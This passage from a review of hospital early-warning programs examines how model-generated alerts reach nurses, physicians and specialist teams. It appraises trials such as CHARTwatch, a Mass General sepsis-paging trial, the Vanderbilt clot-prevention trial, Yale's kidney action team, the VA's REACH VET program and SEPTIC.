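A drop of 10.4 percentage points would mean about one fewer patient with an escalation for every 10 alerted at the threshold. The interval runs from about one in 5 to one in 125, so the benefit could be very large or too small to notice.

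Several checks support the result. Patients with scores just above and just below 65 were similar in age and chronic illness. Scores did not cluster on one side of the threshold, as they might if staff could push a patient's score across it. The researchers also looked for a jump at 65 in patients whose scores nobody saw because their unit had not started yet or was not part of the pilot. They estimated a rise of 2.7 points, which chance could easily explain.

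When the researchers include patients more than 9 points from the threshold on either side, the interval for the estimate includes the possibility of no effect. This is partly because the method relies on a straight line, which fits less well over a wide range, but a large effect would ideally still show up.

It is also unclear what the fall in escalations meant for patients. A nurse who already has the physician at the bedside has less reason to make a rapid response call, so some of the missing calls may be emergencies that the huddle handled rather than prevented. Adding deaths to the combined outcome reduced the estimate from 10.4 to 7.0 points. This may be because some huddles led the team to choose comfort care, so that patients who would have gone to intensive care died on the ward instead. But the estimates also used slightly different ranges of scores, and the intervals are far too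 wide to tell whether this explanation is right. For deaths alone, the data are compatible with anything from 6 fewer to nearly 6 more per 100 patients at the threshold.

Mount Sinai had roughly the opposite pattern, which is another reason not to judge an alert by escalations alone.

The estimate applies only to patients whose scores peaked near 65. More than half of the 771 alerted patients had peak scores above 72 and were outside the main analysis. A patient at 85 may look so ill that the nurse and physician are already talking, and then the alert adds nothing. At 45, the risk is so low that a huddle could hardly reduce it. Gallo and colleagues suggest moving the threshold in steps and repeating the analysis to find the scores at which huddles help most. They also stress that they tested the score, the alert and the huddle together, so a hospital that sent the alert without the huddle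 could not expect the same result.

### CHARTwatch in Toronto

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, part of Unity Health, combined messages to physicians, a set response and regular reports to nurses. Its CHARTwatch system covers a 78-bed general medicine ward with about 4,000 admissions a year. The software collects laboratory results and vital signs every hour and sorts patients into low, medium and high risk of dying or needing intensive care (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022, *From compute to care*).

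When a patient becomes high-risk, a message goes to the charge nurse's phone and to the medical team's mobile phone, which a resident in the hospital usually carries. Twice a day, the charge nurses also get an email with the risk group of every patient on the ward. They use it to plan the next shift, matching experienced nurses with high-risk patients and trying not to give one nurse several of them. A single alert can't help with this planning because it arrives after the charge nurse has assigned the patients.

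A third message goes once a day to the palliative care team, listing the patients who have become high-risk for the first time. The team then asks those patients' physicians whether a consultation would help.

The hospital expected staff to respond to each alert in a defined way, which a committee of physicians and nurses kept revising. Part of the response was to measure vital signs every four hours, the most frequent routine schedule on that ward. A physician must order these checks and a nurse must carry them out. The researchers' standard was at least four sets of vital signs in 24 hours, which was lenient because checks every four hours would give six. Staff met this standard after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022.

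Clinicians had said they could accept two false alerts for each true one. In live use, the system sent nearly three, even when moves to palliative care or to the ward's own step-up beds counted as true alerts. The workload was still light, at 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients. The system waited 48 hours before sending another alert about the same patient, and in March 2022 the hospital capped the total at five per patient after staff complained that a few patients were setting off many alerts.

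Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared patients from the 19 months after the launch with patients from the preceding years. They also looked at the cardiology, respirology and nephrology units, which never had the alerts:

| Comparison | Non-palliative deaths before | After | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with alerts | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
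| Other units, without alerts | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| Change in general medicine relative to the other units | – | – | 0.79 (0.50–1.24) |

Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) bases its headline on the first row, a 26% reduction. The last row is the fairer estimate because it accounts for a slight fall in deaths on units without the alerts, an improvement the ward might have shared anyway. It suggests a 21% reduction, but the interval runs from a halving of the risk to a 24% increase. The two estimates are close, and the second is not evidence that CHARTwatch failed. The general medicine ward had fewer than 300 of these deaths in both periods combined, too few for a precise estimate.

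The patients also changed. Unity Health Toronto counted 1,656 patients who became high-risk in the 43 months before the launch and 482 in the 19 months after it, a drop from about 39 a month to 25. The alerts are unlikely to explain this drop, because a patient becomes high-risk before the first message goes out. The ward may have admitted fewer patients, or healthier ones. The period after the launch also fell during the pandemic, when general medicine took most of the hospital's ward patients with COVID-19. Verma and colleagues gave more weight to patients who resembled those in the other period, which corrects for differences in the data but not for all of the pandemic's effects on the ward.

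The main outcome, death without palliative care, is also hard to interpret. The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine site that appraises studies, lists palliative patients among the exclusions, but CHARTwatch sent the palliative care team a daily list of high-risk patients. If the team took on more dying patients as a result, non-palliative deaths would fall even if just as many people died. Better end-of-life care is a benefit, and the hospital intended it, but it is different from saving lives, which a headline about the "risk of unanticipated death" implies.

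The nurses' contribution to the result is equally hard to isolate. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review of nursing research, notes that charge and bedside nurses used the risk information to monitor and assign patients. Either use could have helped, as could the messages to physicians, and the hospital introduced all of them within a few weeks.

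### Reminders after the physician agrees

At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, a pop-up has warned clinicians about possible sepsis since 2017. *Effect of automated real-time feedback on early sepsis care* (ISRCTN trial registration, 2022) reports that once a clinician had accepted or declined the pop-up, the software gave no further help, and the clinician had to remember several timed steps during a busy shift. In 2018, the hospital met the SEP-1 sepsis care measure for 47% of patients, compared with 55% nationally.

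The hospital therefore built software that checks the record for antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test after a clinician has answered that sepsis is possible. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* (2021) reports that the software is designed to page the clinician responsible for placing the orders if any of these is still missing within an hour of its deadline. In early use in the emergency department, it monitored 711 visits and sent pages in 272. Clinicians followed 38% of the reminders, though some would have ordered the missing item anyway.

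A year-long trial then supplied a comparison group. The hospital switched the pages on and off every seven days, from December 2020 to November 2021, and enrolled 3,269 patients whose clinicians had agreed that sepsis was possible. Care was running late for 1,377 of them:

| Patients whose care was running late | Reminder sent | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All steps ordered in time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
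| All steps delivered in time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Death within 28 days | 8.4% | 8.3% |

About one reminder in 12 led to a complete set of orders that would otherwise have been late or missing, and about one in 18 led to complete care. These are real improvements for a message that takes almost no effort to send. But seven in ten patients with a reminder still did not have all their orders in time. The clinician has at most an hour left when the page arrives, and may be too busy with another emergency to act on it.

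Alternating weeks was a weaker design than true randomization because staff could work out which kind of week it was. Patients entered the trial only when a clinician accepted the pop-up, so knowing that a page might follow could have affected which patients were enrolled. The similar death rates in the two groups suggest that this did not create a large imbalance.

The trial measured the care patients received and had too few patients to detect a modest effect on survival. According to Medicom's conference report *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care*, admissions to intensive care and the need for mechanical ventilation did not differ significantly either. Daniel Leisman, who presented the trial, said the results showed how hard it is to choose the right patients for these treatment steps. Clinicians stopped the antibiotics within 48 hours in about a third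 of cases, and more than two thirds of patients had no bacteria in any culture. Sepsis can be present without a positive culture, but some of these patients probably never had it. A reminder to finish the treatment only gets those patients unneeded care sooner, even though a clinician has confirmed the diagnosis.

### Feedback after the patient has left

At UC San Diego, where emergency nurses answer COMPOSER's pop-up, *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on completed cases, meant to change what physicians would do for their next patient. Checking a chart against SEP-1's 63 steps takes so long that the health system reports only 20 cases a month, about four months after discharge, so most physicians never hear how they did.

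The researchers had a large language model, a small one from Meta, check each chart three times and took the majority answer. Experienced reviewers then went over every case and agreed with the model on 92%. Physicians whose care passed got a congratulatory email, while the others got a summary of the case with each reason for the failure and advice on how to improve the care or the documentation. A few also got a phone call from the director of the sepsis program.

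The trial randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians to this prompt feedback or to the usual feedback, which came only if one of their cases was in the monthly sample. Care met SEP-1 for 82.9% of 180 patients in the prompt feedback group and 70.1% of 121 in the control group. The adjusted difference was 13.0 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 23.4).

Nearly all of this came from one step, giving a large volume of intravenous fluid. Physicians failed this step for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group, compared with 13.2% in the control group. A physician can pass it without giving the fluid by writing down a good reason, such as heart failure. More patients in the feedback group got the full volume, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some physicians may therefore have learned to explain their decisions without changing how they treated patients. That would still have some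 value, since a physician who has to justify not giving fluid has at least considered whether to give it.

The physicians in the trial by Boussina and colleagues knew which group they were in. One physician who rated the trial for KT+, a McMaster University service, worried that this could have influenced which patients the trial's physicians counted as having sepsis. By the end, 30 physicians in the feedback group had eligible patients, compared with 23 in the control group. This difference makes the concern reasonable, although the researchers attribute it to differences in shifts and to physicians who left.

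Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, but the trial was much too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths. A larger trial might not find a difference either. Boussina and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no moderate- or high-quality evidence linking SEP-1 compliance to better survival. CMS now includes the measure in a program that adjusts hospital payments, so a hospital can gain financially from better compliance even if survival does not improve.

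## Specialist teams that advise the treating physician

A physician has about an hour to act on a sepsis alert, but a day or more to act on other predictions, such as those of palliative care needs, blood clots or harm from opioids. In these cases, a hospital can have a model rank patients by risk and ask a specialist nurse, physician or pharmacist to read the charts of those at highest risk. The specialist then gives the treating physician a recommendation.

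Several of these teams work only on weekdays, so this route would not have helped the woman on the surgical ward at two in the morning. It also adds a handover, because the specialist usually can't write the order and the patient benefits only if the treating physician agrees.

### Twelve names a day at Mayo Clinic

*Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota. Software scored every inpatient from 0 to 100 on their likely need for palliative care. Each weekday, an operator removed unsuitable patients, such as those about to go home, and emailed the palliative care team a list of the 12 remaining patients with the highest scores. A team member recorded whether they agreed that each patient needed a consultation. If they agreed, and the patient's unit had started the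 program, the team suggested that the attending clinicians refer the patient.

The researchers limited the list to 12 patients to match what the palliative team could handle. A fixed risk threshold would produce more alerts in weeks with more high-risk patients, whereas a fixed list keeps the workload steady but makes the thirteenth patient wait. That wait is acceptable for palliative care but would be dangerous for sepsis.

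*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (Wilson, Ramar and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial in 12 nursing units between August 2019 and November 2020. Patients in the intervention group got palliative care consultations at 1.44 times the control group's rate (95% interval 1.11 to 1.92). In the data used to plan the trial, about 18% of eligible patients had a consultation without the tool. If the control patients were similar, the program added roughly 8 consultations per 100 patients.

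The odds of readmission were 25% lower at 60 days and 28% lower at 90 days. The researchers call this evidence exploratory, with good reason. The protocol listed readmission within 30 days as an outcome, not 60 or 90. The analysis included only 1,717 of the 2,544 randomized patients. As in SCREEN, the pandemic began partway through the rollout.

In 2026, Mayo Clinic announced a successor, developed with the company Bayesian Health, that also shows guidance to bedside clinicians. In the announcement, Mayo calls the trial's results "validated findings" and presents the lower odds as 25% and 28% reductions in readmissions, which overstates the effect. Mayo also credits the earlier version with better quality of life, though the trial's protocol lists no such outcome and calls for no extra data from patients. Mayo has a financial interest in the product.

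### Advice that physicians declined at Vanderbilt

The main outcome at Mayo was the consultation, so the team needed the attending clinicians to agree only once and could then provide it. At Vanderbilt's children's hospital, hematologists, who specialize in blood disorders, had to persuade other physicians to prescribe a drug.

Children in hospital sometimes develop blood clots in their veins, and low doses of an anticoagulant such as heparin may prevent them. In *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events*, Walker, French and colleagues (2023) tested a model that estimated each child's risk of a clot on admission and every day afterwards. The trial randomized individual hospital stays. If a child in the intervention group had a risk of 2.5% or more, a hematologist checked the chart for reasons not to give an anticoagulant. If there were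 none, the hematologist recommended the drug to the child's team in person or by phone. The team did not see the score, but the hematologist would explain what had raised it if asked.

The model worked well. In the control group, it flagged 50 of the 58 children who developed clots and only about 10% of the others. But most of the children it flagged in the intervention group never got the drug on the hematologists' advice:

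| Stage | Hospital stays | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 974 | 100% |
| Reviewed by a hematologist | 490 | 50% |
| Anticoagulant recommended | 287 | 29% |
| Anticoagulant started | 74 | 8% |

Many children were missed because the hematologists did not review charts on weekends or holidays. The hematologists ruled out another 203 for reasons such as extreme prematurity, upcoming surgery or a high risk of bleeding. The treating teams accepted 25.8% of the recommendations for the remaining children. Teams that declined said that the child was about to go home, that a central line (a tube in a large vein, which can cause clots) would probably come out within a day, or that another specialist had objected. Several teams were worried about bleeding.

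Clots occurred in 77 of 8,717 stays in the intervention group (0.9%) and 58 of 8,710 in the control group (0.7%), a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.10). Walker and colleagues attribute this result to the low acceptance of their advice. The data partly support this explanation. Among flagged children in the control group, 5.4% developed clots. At that rate, even a perfect drug would have prevented only about 4 clots among the 74 treated children. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 40% reduction, or about 23 clots.

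Full acceptance of the recommendations would not have been enough to reach the 40% target either. If all 287 children had been treated, a perfect drug would have prevented about 15 clots. If the hematologists had also worked every day and recommended treatment equally often, it would have prevented about 31, and a real drug would have had to prevent three quarters of those to reach the target.

The drug probably does not work that well. Clots developed in 7 of the 74 treated children (9.5%) and 9 of the 213 whose teams declined the drug (4.2%). The treated children had higher predicted risks, and after adjustment the difference was compatible with chance, but these figures do not suggest a strong benefit. Walker and colleagues suggest the standard dose may have been too low for some children with central lines.

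The physicians were therefore not clearly wrong to be reluctant. About 95 of every 100 flagged children would not have had a clot even without the drug. None of the 74 treated children had a major bleed and 3 had minor ones, but with so few children, the true rate of major bleeds could still be as high as 4%. Walker and colleagues cite earlier studies in support of the drug's safety. Even so, a physician could reasonably decide to wait when a child has a 5% risk of a clot and may go home the next day.

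### Kidney experts in place of a pop-up

The Yale researchers whose kidney injury pop-up had not helped patients then tried a specialist team. F. Perry Wilson, who led the pop-up trial, explained the change in a talk summarized in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (2025). He said an alert can't work if clinicians already know about the problem, don't care about it, have no specific action to take, or can take only actions that make no difference. The group's second pop-up addressed the lack of a specific action by naming drugs to stop, but *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence that patients did better.

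The group concluded that kidney injury has too many causes for one standard message and that each patient needed individual advice. Aklilu, Menez and colleagues (2024) tested such advice at seven hospitals in the Yale and Johns Hopkins health systems in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. Like the first pop-up, the alert was triggered by an injury that had already begun instead of predicting one. It went to a "kidney action team" of one physician and one pharmacist, and never directly to the treating clinicians, according to the trial's public dataset (2026), which has the same title as the paper. Within an hour, the team wrote a note in the patient's record with recommendations on tests, fluids, potassium, acid balance and drugs.

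The software randomized the 4,003 patients only after the team had written a note for each one, and the treating clinicians received the note for only half of them. The researchers could therefore count how many of the recommended actions clinicians would have taken without reading the note.

Clinicians would have taken many of the recommended actions without the team's advice. Within 24 hours, they carried out 33.8% of the delivered recommendations and 24.3% of the undelivered ones. The difference of 9.5 percentage points comes to about 690 extra actions, or one for every three patients who got a note. A hospital that measured only the 33.8% would have credited the team with more than three times its real effect.

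According to Healio's *Kidney care recommendations not alerts increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024), 80% of the specialists' recommendations concerned fluid volume and 55% concerned drugs. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they are probably shares of patients. Aklilu told Healio that far more patients needed changes to their drugs than the team had expected.

Within 14 days, 19.8% of patients whose clinicians got the note had died in hospital, started dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 18.4% of the others. The interval for this 1.4-point difference ran from 1.1 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so a relative reduction of more than about 6% is unlikely. That is close to the limit from the first pop-up trial. Replacing an automatic message with a physician and a pharmacist made the advice more specific and much more expensive, but there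 is no sign that it improved patients' outcomes.

### Advice before the injury

The discussion after Wilson's talk raised the possibility of putting resources into prevention instead. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, tried this at the University of Chicago. A machine-learning score identified patients whose creatinine did not yet show kidney injury. For 89 of them, a kidney specialist examined the patient, wrote a structured note and spoke with the treating team, all within six hours. Another 91 got usual care.

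The score identified patients at high risk, since 39% of the 180 developed kidney injury within a week. Kidney injury was no less common with early consultation, developing in 42% of those patients and 36% of the others, and the average peak change in creatinine was almost the same in both groups. But the trial was too small to reliably detect a fall in moderate or severe injury unless the consultations prevented at least 62% of cases.

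Churpek and colleagues describe BigpAK-2, an international trial in 1,180 surgical patients whose urine tests showed a high risk of kidney injury. Moderate or severe injury developed in 14.4% of patients assigned to a set of recommended preventive measures and 22.3% of those assigned to usual care, a 35% relative reduction. A treatment with an effect of that size could be valuable, but the Chicago trial would probably have missed it.

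The two trials also differed in how much they changed care. In BigpAK-2, 47% of patients in the intervention group got the recommended care, compared with 5% in the control group. In Chicago, clinicians fully followed 48% of the early recommendations, but many of these were about diet and electrolytes. The kidney action team had produced a difference of less than 10 percentage points. Specialists have less to add when ordinary care already includes much of what they recommend.

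Low uptake may not be the whole explanation, though. The difference in care delivered was 9.5 points in the kidney action team's trial and 42 in BigpAK-2. If the team's advice was as effective as the care in BigpAK-2, and the benefit rose in proportion to the extra care delivered, the rate of bad outcomes would have fallen by about 1.5 points. The data from the team's trial make even that small benefit unlikely. This calculation is rough because the trials measured care differently, but it suggests that advice given after the injury is also less effective than prevention.

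### Case reviews that Veterans Affairs required

The US veterans' health system has gone further than offering advice. Its dashboard, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Management (STORM), makes daily estimates of the risk that patients with opioid prescriptions will have an overdose, a suicide-related event or similar harm. *Learning health systems* reports that STORM also lists each patient's risk factors and tracks protective measures, such as a lower dose, physical therapy for pain, or a kit of naloxone, which reverses an overdose.

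In March 2018, a national notice required every medical center to have a team from several professions review the patients in the top 1% of risk. The team had to look at each patient's prescriptions and protective measures and document the review. Clinicians still decided what to prescribe, because the notice did not dictate a treatment.

*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes two experiments that the health system built into the policy. The health system told a randomly chosen half of the centers that they would get extra support and oversight if they completed too few reviews. It also randomly assigned the centers to extend the reviews to the top 5% of risk either 9 or 15 months after the notice. For six months, a patient just below the top 1% would therefore come up for review at some centers but not at others.

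*Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the stepped-wedge trial, all-cause mortality was lower among patients the policy selected for review. This is among the best evidence for any of these specialist routes, because each center's start date was random and deaths are hard to misclassify.

The result seems credible, but its cause is unclear. STORM predicts overdoses and suicide-related events, but many patients on opioids die of other illnesses. Reviewers may have found neglected problems unrelated to opioids, or the reviews may have led to more contact with patients. The comparison mainly measures the effect of reviewing patients between the top 1% and the top 5% of risk, since every center already had to review the top 1%.

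### REACH VET and the suicide-risk list

The same health system runs REACH VET, which uses a model to find patients at high risk of suicide. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Once a month, the software identifies the 0.1% of patients at highest risk at each facility. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reconsiders the patient's treatment, contacts the patient and documents both. The clinician may offer more frequent contact or work with the patient to write a safety plan for a crisis.

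At first, many names reached only the coordinator. In March 2017, clinicians acknowledged only half of them. By December 2018, they acknowledged 91%, and the share of flagged patients who were successfully contacted had risen from 32% to 61%. A national program with dashboards and required notes can evidently get clinicians to respond, though this one took almost two years.

The benefit is hard to measure because the model selects people at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore made three comparisons. In their unadjusted figures, the share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after they joined the list than in the six months before. Among patients just below the cutoff, the share fell by 4 points, leaving a difference of 6. But in the years before the program, patients with equally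 high scores had already improved by 4 points more than those just below the cutoff. Subtracting that leaves a reduction of about 2 points attributable to REACH VET.

After adjustment for age and sex, the reduction was 5 points, more than double the unadjusted estimate. Such basic adjustments should not change the result that much, so the smaller figure is safer. Even that figure is reliable only if the groups followed similar trends, and the researchers found small differences in the trends before patients joined the list. Flagged patients also had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions than expected and more new safety plans, but their mortality was no different.

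A longer follow-up did not change the picture for deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, analyzed 266,246 observations:

| Period after joining the list | Ratio for suicide (95% interval) | Ratio for death from any cause (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 (0.83–1.69) | 1.03 (0.93–1.15) |
| 12 months | 1.25 (0.94–1.67) | 1.04 (0.95–1.13) |
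| 24 months | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) | 1.03 (0.95–1.12) |

Suicide is rare even among the patients REACH VET flags, so the suicide figures can't show that the program fails. About 28 of every 10,000 flagged patients died by suicide within six months. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. Vanderbilt's suicide-alert trial had a less extreme version of the same problem. The figures for deaths from all causes are more informative, and they make a reduction of more than about 5% in those deaths over one or two years unlikely.

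Dent and colleagues suggest that the program may be more helpful to people who attempt suicide than to those who die by it, who are more often older men and tend to use more lethal methods. That would explain why the study found a fall in attempts but not in deaths. The program could also have slightly reduced both, with the fall in deaths too small for the study to detect.

### Power to act and power to advise

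Physicians seem more willing to follow advice they have asked for. In the Chicago trial, the treating teams fully followed 41% of the early specialists' recommendations about drugs, fluids and blood pressure support. Control-group teams that had requested a consultation themselves followed 68% of such recommendations. The 68% figure comes from only 22 recommendations, and those patients already had kidney injury or another visible problem, so the advice was more obviously urgent. Still, a specialist team working from a model's list always starts at a disadvantage because the treating physician has not asked for its advice.

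A hospital can reduce the disadvantage by making referral the default. In the *Palliative Connect* program, a model's predictions triggered palliative care consultations. *Recognising dying* reports that consultations rose by 74%, but the patients' own teams accepted only 57% of those the model triggered. In the Be-A-PAL trial, patients with advanced cancer were referred unless their oncologist opted out. Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care* reports that 43.9% of patients in the default group got palliative care, compared with 8.3% in the control group. That is about 36 more patients per 100, compared with roughly 8 more at Mayo. The patients and settings were different, but a gap this large suggests that the default mattered.

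Defaults are easiest to justify when the action is a conversation that the patient can decline. An automatic order for heparin is harder to justify because it could cause a bleed in a child whose physician had a good reason not to give the drug. One compromise would be to let specialists act within narrow limits. For example, a pharmacist could correct a drug dose for poor kidney function under a standing order and leave decisions about fluids to the treating team. The kidney action team never had that authority, so its trial didn't test whether such authority would have helped.

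Giving a specialist team more authority helps patients only if the team has a treatment that works. When Kaiser's physicians call in palliative care after an alert, the specialists can start helping during the same visit. A kidney team that could order everything it recommended would no longer depend on others to act on its advice, but it might still have no treatment that reverses the injury. Before hiring a specialist team, a hospital can estimate the most events the team could prevent, as in the blood-clot example, from the number of patients it would review, the share it could treat and the share whose treatment would change. If even a perfect treatment would prevent only 4 events, the hospital needs to fix the route from score to treatment before it runs a trial of 17,000 patients.

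## Separating the effect of the route from everything else

Kaiser's hospitals got extra staff, training and new rules along with the remote nurses, so a hospital that copied only the remote nurses might get most of the benefit or none. RWJBarnabas also made other changes when it began messaging response teams, but Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, links the lower mortality to the messages alone.

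SCREEN's alert also came as part of a package of changes, as manual screening often does. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a 2026 review of 17 studies, found that 11 combined screening with other changes, most often a new sepsis protocol, and six tested screening alone.

### Six numbers multiplied together

The calculation for the blood-clot trial, which followed flagged children from the alert to the drug, can be extended to any route:

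Deaths prevented = patients at risk × sensitivity × share reviewed × share judged correctly × share treated in time × benefit of earlier treatment

Each share is a fraction of the patients who remained after the previous step. The invented example below covers 10,000 hospital stays, in which 300 patients will deteriorate. Both routes use the same model.

| Term | Pop-up | Nurse route | Can the route change it? |
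|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at risk | 300 | 300 | No |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% | Only through the alert threshold |
| Share reviewed | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| Share judged correctly | 70% | 80% | Yes |
| Share treated in time | 60% | 50% | Yes |
| Deaths prevented per patient treated earlier | 10% | 10% | Very little |
| Deaths prevented | 3.8 | 5.7 | |

The nurse route prevents about two more deaths because nurses review more of the alerts and recognize more of the sick patients. It loses some of that advantage because the nurse then has to find someone who can prescribe. If this handover cut timely treatment from 50% to 33%, the two routes would prevent the same number of deaths.

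Minnesota's sepsis lessons failed at the review step, because nurses almost never opened them. Vanderbilt's blood-clot program lost patients at both review and treatment.

A route can also affect sensitivity indirectly. If a remote nurse screens out false alarms, the hospital can set a lower threshold without overwhelming the ward.

The last term depends mainly on the disease and on what would have happened anyway. Most patients in Stanford's sepsis trial were already on antibiotics, so no recipient could have added much.

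The formula leaves out harm from false alerts. It also leaves out patients whom an extra nurse finds without the score, and these patients could account for much of the benefit of a program that hires staff.

Even a worthwhile difference in deaths between routes would be very hard to detect. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 patients trigger an alert, as at Kaiser, and 20% of those 800 die. A trial would need about 435,000 flagged patients on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-death difference in the table. At 16,000 alerts a year, Kaiser would need more than 50 years to fill both groups, so researchers who compare routes directly have good reason to measure the care patients receive.

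### SEPTIC: one alert, different recipients

*Pragmatic, multicentre, factorial, randomised controlled trial of sepsis electronic prompting* (Brodie, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for SEPTIC, which comes closest to a direct test of who should get an alert. Between November 2023 and April 2024, software at NewYork-Presbyterian randomly assigned patients to no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescriber, or alerts to both. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) lists 25,668 participants in the emergency department trial, and Syfrah (2023) lists another 12,284 in a parallel trial on the wards.

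A simple rule triggers the alert, based on signs of inflammation throughout the body such as fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing. The woman on the surgical ward had all three at two in the morning, so she would have triggered it. Many patients without sepsis would too, because injuries and ordinary viral infections can cause the same signs. The alert pops up when the nurse or prescriber opens the chart.

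The main outcome is whether staff collect blood for a lactate test and two sets of cultures, and give a new intravenous antibiotic or similar drug, all within three hours of the first alert. For patients in the no-alert group, the software records when the alert would have appeared, so the three-hour clock starts the same way for everyone.

This is a factorial trial, which tests two interventions separately and together. Suppose 30% of patients get all three steps in time without an alert, 34% with the nurse alert, 33% with the prescriber alert and 35% with both. Together, the alerts add 5 percentage points, less than the sum of their separate effects (4 + 3 = 7), so they must prompt some of the same care. A hospital could drop the prescriber alert, lose only 1 point and interrupt far fewer physicians.

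Comparing the nurse-only and prescriber-only groups is the most useful way to decide who should receive the alert. If the four groups are equal in size and about 30% of patients get complete care without an alert, the emergency trial could reliably detect a difference of about 2.3 percentage points between these two groups, and the ward trial could detect about 3.3.

No results appear to have been published by early December 2026, more than two years after follow-up ended in July 2024.

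SEPTIC sends both recipients a pop-up, so its forthcoming results won't show whether a phone call from a remote nurse or a visit from a rapid response nurse would work better. Staff may also respond differently to a machine-learning score with fewer false alarms. Better care may not reduce deaths either. At Massachusetts General, reminder pages led to more complete sepsis treatment but similar mortality.

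The registration lists different eligibility rules for the two alerts, which could complicate the comparison. A patient becomes ineligible for the prescriber alert once someone has ordered sepsis treatment, but for the nurse alert only once staff have collected the tests or completed the treatment. This makes sense in practice because a nurse can still speed up a waiting order. But if the researchers applied the rules separately in each group, the nurse group would include some patients already further along in their care, who would be more likely to finish the three steps in time whoever got the alert.

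### Changing the score or the team

A trial in the University of Maryland Medical System varies the score instead of the recipient. According to Syfrah (2025), it began in February 2026, plans to include 150,000 patients at eight hospitals and should have its main data by December 2027. Unit staff will see a sepsis score, a deterioration score, both or neither, in a combined factorial and stepped-wedge design. Each score rates risk over the next four hours from 1 (green) to 4 (red).

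The main outcome is how quickly staff measure vital signs after a score rises from 1 or 2 to 3 or 4. This measures only the review step, since a nurse may check the patient's blood pressure sooner without anyone changing the treatment. The researchers will also count deterioration events, but the deterioration score's definition of these events includes rapid response calls, which a red score may prompt.

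The trial may show whether a sepsis score adds anything when staff can already see a general deterioration score. Few hospitals have tested this, though many run several scores at once. The trial will not help a hospital decide whom to alert.

*Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (Yende, Talisa and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pittsburgh trial that varied which team responded to alerts about patients who had already gone home. The researchers randomized 1,286 adults who had been in hospital with sepsis or a lung infection. A risk model helped select them, but the alerts came from their answers to questionnaires sent twice a week. The standard team was four remote nurses, who contacted the patient's usual clinicians when necessary. The enhanced team had two other nurses and two nurse practitioners, who could diagnose problems, order tests and start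 treatment themselves. Each team used either a short or a long set of questions.

| Outcome within 90 days | Usual care | Standard team | Enhanced team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 399 | 333 | 554 |
| Deaths | 26 (6.5%) | 25 (7.5%) | 38 (6.9%) |
| Odds of more days alive at home (95% interval) | Reference | 0.92 (0.69–1.23) | 0.99 (0.77–1.28) |

Neither team helped patients overall, and the data do not show that one was better than the other. The group sizes differ because the software gradually assigned more patients to whichever version seemed to be working best.

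The enhanced team had authority to treat, which should have removed a handover, but its patients did not benefit more. The team also made virtual visits in the first week, reviewed patients' drugs and helped them record their wishes for care. If its patients had benefited more, the trial could not have shown whether the authority or the extra work was the reason.

Only 60% of the patients assigned to monitoring enrolled, and they answered 56% of the questionnaires, so the teams got about a third of the answers they would have had with full participation. The nurses responded to more than 94% of alerts. Low participation may not explain the lack of benefit, because the results were similar among patients who took part. In interviews, patients who had triggered an alert said the response was mostly a referral to their primary care physician or the emergency department. The usual-care group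 also got follow-up calls, and 79% of its members in the hospital system's own insurance plan saw a primary care clinician within 30 days.

Among patients aged 65 or older, 48% went back to hospital with the standard team, 39% with the enhanced team and 30% with usual care. Yende and colleagues suggest that alerts may have led clinicians to send older patients back. Younger patients had fewer readmissions with either team than with usual care. The researchers had planned to compare age groups, but they also compared many other subgroups, so the difference between age groups needs confirmation.

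### The main studies side by side

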